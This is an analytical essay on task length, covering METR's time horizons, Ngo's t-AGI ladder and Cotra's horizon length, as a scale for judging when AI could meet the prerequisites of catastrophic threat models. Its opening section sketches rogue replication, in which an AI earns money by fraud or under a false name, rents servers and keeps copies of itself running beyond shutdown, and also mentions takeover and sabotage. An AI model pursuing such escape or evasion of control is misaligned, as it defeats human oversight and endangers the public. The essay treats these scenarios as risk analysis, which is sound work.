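# Task length as a scale for the AI capabilities that misalignment scenarios require

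## Why risk scenarios need a scale of AI capability

Task length measures an AI system's capability by the time a skilled person would need for the tasks it can do. If a skilled programmer needs two hours to find and repair a certain fault, an AI system that can do the same can do a two-hour task, however long the system itself takes. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a conceptual version in 2023, a ladder of levels he called t-AGI. Since 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published measurements of task length, which it calls time horizons. People who study catastrophic risks from AI use the measure to judge how close present systems are to being dangerous. Whether it suits that purpose depends on which capabilities the dangers require.

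### Threat models and prerequisites

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. One of the simplest is rogue replication, in which an AI system runs and spreads copies of itself outside its developer's control. METR (2024) links it to the abilities to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown, and adapt to new challenges. The system might first earn money, perhaps by fraud or by freelance programming under a false name. It would then open accounts with companies that rent out servers and choose machines powerful enough to run a large model. Finally, it would install a copy of itself there and keep the copy running by replacing machines that fail, moving when a provider closes its account, and finding new income when the old source ends.

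Each step in that plan requires some capability. A capability that an AI must have before a given threat model can happen is called a prerequisite, and the AI needs all of the prerequisites at once. For example, if it writes excellent code for paying clients but cannot get past a server company's identity check, it never acquires a computer. A missing prerequisite is therefore a reason to think that the scenario cannot happen yet. If the AI has every prerequisite, the scenario is possible, but the AI would also have to be disposed to try, which is the problem of misalignment (an AI pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), and people would have to fail to stop it.

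Other threat models require different capabilities. In a takeover, AI systems gain control over human institutions against human wishes, which presumably requires skill at strategy or persuasion that a self-copying program would not need. Disempowerment is a broader term for humans losing effective influence over their future, whether through a takeover or gradually, as they hand over one decision after another. The essay *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* places its scenario at roughly human-level AI, far beyond the models of its time but short of superintelligence.

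Developers have begun to tie precautions to points of this kind. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a threshold that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has set for itself. Anthropic will reach it when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to make its models harder to steal and to set up monitoring across its AI development. This plan works only if someone can tell how far away the threshold is.

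### Why "AGI" is too coarse

Public debate often reduces AI capability to a single threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asks when it will arrive. Definitions of AGI differ, however. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a newsletter article, takes AGI to mean AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* takes it to mean automated systems that outperform humans on most tasks. A system could meet the second definition but not the first, because a job combines many tasks and requires knowing which of them to do.

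Both thresholds also differ from the capability levels that the threat models require. Rogue replication takes a handful of skills and could happen well before AI can replace most accountants or project managers. Seizing control of a state is beyond any ordinary worker, so a system could replace most workers and still be unable to do it.

AI systems are also uneven in what they can do. In November 2026 OpenAI published success rates for the agents that its own researchers use. According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring model training, 72% at answering technical questions, 29% at building environments for training and testing models, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra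 at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its own index of general capability. Zvi's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Ethan Mollick, a prominent commentator on AI, considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". That may be a fair description, but we cannot infer from it whether the model could rent a server under a false name.

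Other scales grade AI by its effects (such as how many workers it replaces), by the breadth of its skills, or by speed, as Anthropic's threshold does. Effects can be measured only after they happen, and a system with broad skills or high speed may still lose track of what it is doing during a long task.

Task length is measured in human time, a unit people already have a feel for. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a Planned Obsolescence post by someone who works at METR, calls human time the most useful framework for making test results intuitive. Task length also puts very different tests on one axis. An ordinary benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, covers a narrow band of difficulty. Models start near zero and improve until they get nearly everything right, and then researchers write a harder benchmark whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. In the AXRP podcast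 interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that METR wanted a vertical axis that spans all of these benchmarks. The same axis can hold picking out the file most likely to contain a password, which takes a person a few seconds; writing a short script to process a table, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes; and repairing a neural network whose internal representations someone has scrambled, which takes an engineer about eight hours.

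The third attraction is that anyone with a budget can measure task length by paying skilled people to do the tasks and timing them. Measurement becomes harder as the tasks grow longer. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

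Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, doubted that time captures difficulty at all. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how, and in some sense the equation is harder. Rein accepted the point but defended the choice of time. He said that benchmarks already track problems that fewer and fewer people can solve, and that models are brilliant by that standard. Such benchmarks don't show that a model able to answer Olympiad mathematics questions may still struggle with an everyday errand. METR wants to set expertise aside and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though Rein called this speculative. The choice makes some sense for threat models, because little in the replication plan above takes genius, but an AI would have to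 complete a great many ordinary steps.

### Human time and running time

METR tests agents, which are AI models combined with tools and a program (a "scaffold") that lets them act over many steps. For example, an agent can read a file, run a command, look at the result and decide what to do next. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe the abilities involved as planning, using tools and working autonomously toward goals over extended periods. The same model can do better or worse with another scaffold, so a measurement always applies to the model and scaffold together.

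An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate (50% unless stated otherwise). This rate is an average, and the agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, which has a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

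A model's 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person. People commonly misread it as meaning that the model can work unattended for 16 hours, an interpretation METR rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a programmer writes in several drafts, and they have less to look up. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a 16-hour task in a little over three hours.

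The opposite confusion also occurs, because companies advertise running time. Rodriguez recounts that in late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours while building a chat application. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from around the same time, was 4 hours and 50 minutes. The two figures are compatible because an agent can run for days on work that never gets harder than an afternoon of programming.

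OpenAI's data include both the time a task would take a person and the time agents spend running. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also counts running time in "agent workdays", each of them eight hours of continuous operation, and found that these had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 per researcher per day. The higher figure is about 46 hours a day, which is possible only because most researchers run several agents at once. Running time does not show how hard the tasks were.

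### Why the axis is logarithmic

Charts of task length almost always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two. Such an axis is hard to avoid because the data cover so wide a range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On an ordinary chart one metre tall, with 12 hours at the top, GPT-3.5 would be less than a millimetre from the bottom and GPT-4 about half a centimetre. A logarithmic chart spreads the same models over ten and a half doublings.

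Such an axis also makes steady exponential growth easy to see. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d), and so log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The second expression is a straight line with slope 1/d. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time d.

One competent person may take several times as long as another on the same task, which is why Rein and his colleagues average the logarithms of the times. If the human times are all off by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

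On the chart, a factor of 2.3 is little more than one doubling, and even a hundredfold error is only about seven. A forecaster who expects the doublings to continue can treat such an error as a delay. But for someone asking whether a current system meets a prerequisite, a hundredfold error is the difference between an hour's work and two and a half working weeks.

Equal steps on the axis are also not equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

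### From task length to takeover

Using the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete to judge whether an AI could take over or disempower people rests on five assumptions. The reasoning would be that this threat model requires tasks of a certain length, so the capability exists if the best agents now complete tasks of that length. The same assumptions are needed to conclude that the scenario cannot happen yet because agents cannot complete such tasks.

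The first concerns how reliable an agent must be, which depends on the purpose. A company can check the work of an agent that fails half the time and have it try again, but an agent in hiding may get only one attempt at some steps.

A task's length also depends on the reference worker, the person whose hours define it. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no knowledge of the project could do in two hours. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that experts in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than the benchmark times. If METR timed those experts instead, the same agent would then have a much shorter horizon.

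The measured tasks also have to come from the same domain as the work in the scenario. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, partly because the threat models that most concern METR depend on those fields. Winning over officials or running a company is different work, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

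Test tasks are also tidy, in that they are self-contained and have clear instructions and a score that a computer can assign. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of features of real work that the tasks lack or rarely include: other agents to coordinate or compete with, tight limits on resources, and mistakes that have consequences. A takeover would involve all three, and the other agents would include people who fight back. Milder untidiness may already matter. When the best systems had a horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI observed that most emails take less than an hour to write and that people were still writing them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. The meaning of a horizon also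 becomes uncertain at the far end of the scale. METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone.

The last assumption is that the work cannot be split into independent parts. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. If a plan for seizing power is more like the thousand problems, many copies of an agent with a one-hour horizon might carry it out together, and the short horizon would be weak evidence of safety.

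## The t-AGI ladder

Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, proposed a conceptual version of the scale in a 2023 blog post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He wanted to replace the single threshold of AGI with a continuous scale that compares AI with people working under time limits. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-hour AGI, for example, would do most cognitive tasks better than most experts could in an hour.

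### What the definition requires

"Most cognitive tasks" covers every field of mental work but allows exceptions. One reader asked what to call a system that is a one-second AGI at some tasks and a one-day AGI at others. The natural answer is to grade it by the longest time limit at which it still beats the experts on more than half of all tasks. But that grade depends on how the tasks are listed, and Ngo provides no list. The same system's grade would change if programming were listed as one task rather than as a separate task for each programming language.

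Ngo chose experts as the comparison group because most people have hardly any experience with most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or coding means little. He doubted that the exact standard of expertise would matter much.

The time limit applies only to the human. The AI may run for any length of time and in any number of copies. Ngo left both unrestricted because he expected the main obstacle to be getting an AI to do a task at all. He thought that once an AI could do a task, doing it would almost always take a negligible share of the world's computing power.

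In symbols, let h(x, t) be the quality of work that the median expert produces on task x in time t, and let a(x) be the quality of the AI's work. The system is a t-AGI if

a(x) > h(x, t) for more than half of all tasks x.

Experts seldom do worse with more time, so h rises with t, and a system that reaches one rung of the ladder has also reached every rung below it. Ngo gave examples for six rungs:

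| Time limit for the experts | Work the AI would have to do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures, telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, blurring part of a photograph in an editing program |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions, doing therapy |
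| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps, running experiments, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects, writing an operating system, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Practically everything |

The ladder stops at a year because Ngo thinks that longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be broken into parts. A reader objected that learning a profession also takes more than a year. An AI that could do every existing job but couldn't learn a new one would still leave work for people.

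Ngo added a second number to describe AI that is far beyond any individual. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. Another reader pointed out that nobody could run that comparison, since eight billion people can't collaborate on one task. The notation is more useful for smaller groups. For instance, an AI might have to outwit a company's security team of 20 people who have a week to find an intruder.

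### Cotra's horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used time as a measure of difficulty in an earlier report, published in 2020. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The estimate depends heavily on the "effective horizon length", which Cotra defines, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to reveal whether a small change to it has improved or worsened its performance. She measures this in seconds of the model's own experience. A model that predicts the next word can be scored after every word, but it might take years to tell whether a change to a model that runs a company has helped.

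Her formula is

training computation = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model. The model must train on K·P^α horizons, where K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8.

Cotra considers a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10^11 operations per second and about three billion parameters. The model would need about 65 billion hour-long rounds of practice and about 2 × 10^25 operations, which she estimates would cost $200 million. If one second of play were enough to tell a better model from a worse one, the formula would give a cost of about $56,000.

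Horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She therefore calculated the cost of transformative AI for a short, a medium and a long range of horizons:

| Range | Median horizon | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 operations |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 operations |
| Long | About 1 year | 10^38 operations |

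Cotra's horizon describes how a system learns, whereas Ngo's t describes what the finished system can do. The two can differ, because a system might learn from short exercises and then manage long projects. Cotra listed several ways this could happen: human trainers might reward steps that usually lead to good results, a model might chain many short pieces of reasoning together, or habits learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. She noted that OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota learned to play strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

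The two ideas are easy to confuse. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, argues that METR's measurements rule out her shortest range, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. This argument treats her horizon as the length of task an AI can do. On her own definition, the measurements lend some support to shorter horizons. AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that about 90% of training was predicting the next word, and models trained that way were already completing tasks that take people up to an hour. The support is limited, since companies were also adding longer tasks to the training. AI Futures Project says its use of "time horizon" comes more from Ngo than from Cotra.

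### Why longer tasks should be harder

One of Ngo's reasons, which he borrowed from Cotra, is that training on long tasks takes much more computation. It also takes more real time, so developers can collect fewer examples. A model can practise predicting the next word billions of times, but AI Futures Project points out that learning from a billion ten-hour video games would require ten billion hours of play.

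Another reason is that a language model moves further from its training data as a task goes on. Its own earlier words and actions make up more and more of its input, and an early mistake can put it in a situation that no training example covered. AI Futures Project recommends watching Claude play Pokémon to see this kind of failure. In 2025 Claude spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, often forgetting where it was or repeating what it had already done.

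Ngo also thinks that coherence over time, the ability to pursue one aim through many steps, is a very hard problem. Humans still struggle with it although, he assumes, evolution selected strongly for it. One reader doubted that our ancestors needed to stay coherent for more than a day, while another replied that they had to plan months ahead where to live and hunt. If evolution never selected strongly for long-term planning, our difficulty with it is little evidence of how hard it would be for a machine.

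All of these except coherence are obstacles to training, and developers can work on them. AI Futures Project quotes METR's suggestion that horizons may have grown faster from 2024 because developers began rewarding models for completing whole tasks. Ngo put little weight on the idea that current model designs are bad at long tasks, because he expected fixes. His argument is good reason to expect AI to master short tasks before long ones, but we can't infer from it how long the delay will be.

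### Byrnes on expertise and new concepts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that the clock doesn't count what the expert learned before starting the task. The physicist Ed Witten can answer many questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions he built over years, and the AI of 2023 could not have answered them at all. Byrnes once helped design an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he could say immediately how a weaker laser would affect its performance. The hard part was building the concepts, and nothing on the internet could have replaced that work.

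He therefore preferred to ask how many months it would take to train someone who had already read the entire internet to do a task. Ngo replied that this measure would miss a great deal. With no training, a college graduate could play a long video game to the end, summarise a whole book or spend a month planning an event, and the AI of the time could do none of these.

Ngo's framework already covers the task of spending a month on new lidar research, which requires a one-month AGI. He considered it unfair to compare GPT-4 with the lidar expert on questions about the very device the expert had been studying, because GPT-4 probably knew things about lidar in general that the expert didn't. Byrnes suggested letting Witten pick a question that no AI could answer. Ngo answered that an AI could also pick a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes called that cheating, since the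 AI would fail Witten's question even with a thousand years to think. For Ngo, though, the whole point was to compare an AI with unlimited time to a human with limited time.

By the end Byrnes had narrowed his claim to differences between tasks of the same length. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person a month, and he thought AI might soon be able to do it, if it couldn't already. He considered a month of original lidar research "forever beyond LLMs" (large language models) without new algorithms. Ngo accepted that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once and predicted only that it would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect. He added that an AI might soon write a passable summary of a long book but wouldn't beat what an expert could write in a month until much later, because the expert would also be exploring a rich set of new concepts.

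The Witten example doesn't refute Ngo's definition, since a system can lose on a few specialist questions and still win on most tasks. But Byrnes is right that t doesn't count earlier learning, and this problem isn't limited to geniuses. An experienced manager may know within seconds which colleague will block a proposal, but may have needed years in the organisation to learn it. Byrnes is also right that two tasks can each take a month and differ greatly in how much new understanding they require. His "forever" was a much bolder forecast, and progress on software tasks can't settle it, because he had already explained the success of coding assistants by saying that most programming resembles something on the internet.

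### Steady or accelerating growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, asked Ngo when AI would pursue goals coherently over several days. Ngo called his answer "very haphazard". He thought AI was at the one-second level in 2023 and guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five and a half months. That would put several days of coherence six or seven years away.

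Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He wrote down his own numbers next to his guess at Ngo's, in seconds:

| Year | Ngo (as Kokotajlo guessed) | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | Infinity |
| 2029 | 10,000 | |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 | |

He gave two reasons for the jump after 2026. He expected AI that was very good at all 2,000-second tasks (about half an hour) to generalise to much longer ones with only a little more training. He also expected it to automate much of AI research, which would bring 10,000-second tasks within reach in under a year and speed up research again.

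The first reason goes back to Cotra's question about training. Kokotajlo traced the disagreement to whether an AI needs much practice on long tasks or can learn mostly from short ones. AI Futures Project later added a reason to expect that learning mostly from short tasks could work. People handle long projects by dividing them into stages and by using general skills such as planning, remembering and learning what they lack. An AI that acquired these skills might need fewer new abilities to progress from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks than from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases.

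METR's measured horizon of 16 hours (57,600 seconds) is far above either forecast for 2026, but it doesn't settle the matter, because METR tests a set of mostly technical tasks and Kokotajlo was forecasting AI that can do practically all intellectual tasks of a given length. The measured growth rate is more informative. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration from 2024. Ngo's rough guess was therefore close to the long-run rate. The later speed-up fits Kokotajlo's forecast better, though it could also be a change from one steady rate to another. Kokotajlo warned that the two views would hardly diverge until it was "pretty much too late" to act on the difference.

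### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo thought in 2023 that AI was close to the one-minute level and a couple of years from the one-hour level. He also thought it more likely than not that, by the end of 2025, AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. People bet on this on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, under the question *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks before 2026?* Its creator, who had promised to invite counterexamples and judge them personally, settled it as "no" on 17 January 2026.

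This test was stricter than Ngo's definition, which requires a ten-minute AGI to beat most experts on most tasks, so a few counterexamples would not disqualify it. One of the traders' early examples also illustrates Byrnes's point about prior learning. The trader had just spent five to ten minutes making a table's filters save automatically, and said no AI of the time could have done it without specific knowledge of the code. The change took him only minutes because he already knew the program.

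Ngo also expected AI to design, write and distribute whole apps on its own, except the most complex ones. Anthropic's account of Claude building a chat application supports the prediction about designing and writing, but Anthropic sells the model, and the account does not cover distribution. Ngo expected the best humans to still be better at pursuing a plan over several days, and he was probably right. Claude Opus 4.5, released near the end of 2025, had a time horizon of under five hours even on METR's tidy technical tasks.

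Some of the other predictions are hard to score. Ngo expected AI to do better than most peer reviewers. Traders on another Manifold question, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, gave this a 73% chance in August 2025, but under the rules Ngo himself would decide the outcome. He also expected neural networks to have proved at least one new theorem. A trader on a market about this prediction, *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem*, complained of having no idea how significant the result had to be. Ngo acknowledged another weakness in his evidence. He had devised the framework two years before publishing it, and would not have published it if he had changed his mind in the meantime.

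### How a t-AGI differs from a time horizon

METR has linked its measurements to Ngo's ladder, but they cover a narrower range of tasks. In an explanation quoted by AI Futures Project, METR says it chose one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone for its forecasts partly because of a claim by Ngo. He claimed that a one-month AGI would surpass people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo was describing an AI that beats most experts at most cognitive tasks. An agent could reach a one-month horizon on METR's software tasks without being able to found a startup.

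The most obvious difference is breadth. The critical essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* describes METR as hoping for an "omnibenchmark" that could measure roughly any model on roughly any task. The tasks METR has used are much narrower, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists among its limitations doubts about whether its results hold outside the tests. Even within programming, it is uncertain how well scores translate to real work. One forecaster at AI Futures Project extended his range for the horizon a superhuman coder would need up to 1,200 years, because he thought an AI might need a score that high on METR's tests to handle a few months of real work.

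A t-AGI also has to produce better work than most experts, whereas an agent in METR's tests only has to complete the task. Ngo made the same distinction when he told Byrnes that AI would be able to write a passable summary of a long book well before it could write one better than an expert could produce in a month.

The two measures also use human time differently. METR records how long people need to finish a task, while Ngo stops the experts at time t and compares their work so far with the AI's. His measure therefore applies to work that has no natural end, such as improving a business plan. METR would first have to decide what counts as finishing such work.

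An agent with a 16-hour software horizon is therefore not a 16-hour AGI. A 16-hour AGI would have to do most cognitive tasks, including negotiating deals, reviewing scientific papers and running experiments, better than most experts could in two working days. Some threat models, such as rogue replication, require less than that. A 16-hour AGI may still fall short of what others require, because a t-AGI can do worse than experts on a minority of tasks, which could include persuading officials or evading investigators.

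## How a time horizon is measured

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human times. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. METR kept this method when it enlarged its task set in January 2026, but the new tasks changed its estimates of individual models' horizons and of the speed of progress.

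### Timing people

METR's first task set, TH1, has 170 tasks from three collections. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original paper, describes 66 tasks that each take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands) and offers "run.sh" among the choices. METR wrote these short tasks so that it could measure models from before 2023. Another 97 tasks take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to achieve a roughly 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies. The last seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems, and METR rates each at eight hours.

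METR hires software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists, whom it calls baseliners, and times them as they do the tasks. For TH1 it used more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because two is the square root of one times four.

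Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. In the two collections of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. For example, someone who gives up after six hours has no effect on the average, although their failure suggests that the task is long. Where METR has no usable human time for a task, its researchers estimate one.

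### From success rates to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. Many tasks have a right answer. Others produce a score, such as how fast a program runs, and for these METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, the agent has to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

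METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and P is 50%.

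Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the agent succeeds about 77% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, and the agent succeeds about 23% of the time. An agent with the same one-hour horizon and a b of 2 would succeed on about 98% of the 15-minute tasks and 2% of the four-hour ones. The horizon alone is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent succeeds on much shorter or longer tasks.

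METR chooses the values of h and b that make the agent's record of successes and failures most likely. To give similar tasks less weight, it groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so 25 variants of one task count as much as five unrelated tasks.

METR chose 50% partly for practical reasons. Agents both succeed and fail often near the middle of the curve, so METR has plenty of evidence about where the middle is. A 95% horizon would depend on rare failures, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* concludes that the data are too limited to measure one with confidence. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which it reads off the same curve. In the example above, the 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes.

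METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling its data at random and repeating the calculation. It draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and fits the curve again. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. These intervals are wide because two tasks that take people the same time can differ much in difficulty for an AI. If a set happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together, so METR trusts the slope of the trend more than any single model's value.

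The method depends on human time being a good predictor of AI success. In TH1 it is, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 83% of the variation across tasks in the models' average success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language account of the results, suggests that human time predicts success because agents often seem to have the skills and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

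METR's records of failed runs fit this explanation. Its researchers read 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so only twice. But o1 gave up too early 16 times, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not fully comparable, because o1 solved more of the tasks and its remaining failures came from harder ones. Still, an agent that notices a mistake and tries something else can get through many more steps before it fails.

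### The trend in TH1 and TH1.1

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The original paper covered models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Across these models, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). After METR added models released later in 2025, the doubling time for TH1 was 196 days.

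TH1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53. It changed or removed tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these. The estimated speed of progress depends on the task set and on the starting year:

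| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures for the period since 2019 agree partly because they share data. METR didn't test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it used their old horizons in both calculations. The comparison since 2023 is a better test of what the new tasks changed. Horizons of older models went down and those of newer models went up, which made the line steeper:

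| Model | TH1, minutes (95% interval) | TH1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

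GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% after METR changed its tasks and testing software, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The new software made little difference. On the new tasks, for instance, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

The formula shows how a modest change in the tasks can have such a large effect. If b is 0.6, raising the horizon from 138 to 214 minutes requires GPT-5's success rate on 138-minute tasks to rise from 50% to 59%. Adding a few tasks that the model is good at could do that. METR also revised the human times for 26 tasks, and a model's horizon goes up if METR re-rates a task it can solve from two hours to three. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so TH1 and TH1.1 measure slightly different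 things.

A mistake in the human times can also change the slope if it affects short tasks more than long ones. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems whose lengths other people had estimated. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that set, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR suggests that the estimates assumed an engineer who already knew the code, which may have made the easy problems look too short. That would make the horizons of weaker models too low and improvement look faster than it was.

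How METR fits the curve affects the measured horizon less. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals about five and a half weeks of progress.

### The ceiling

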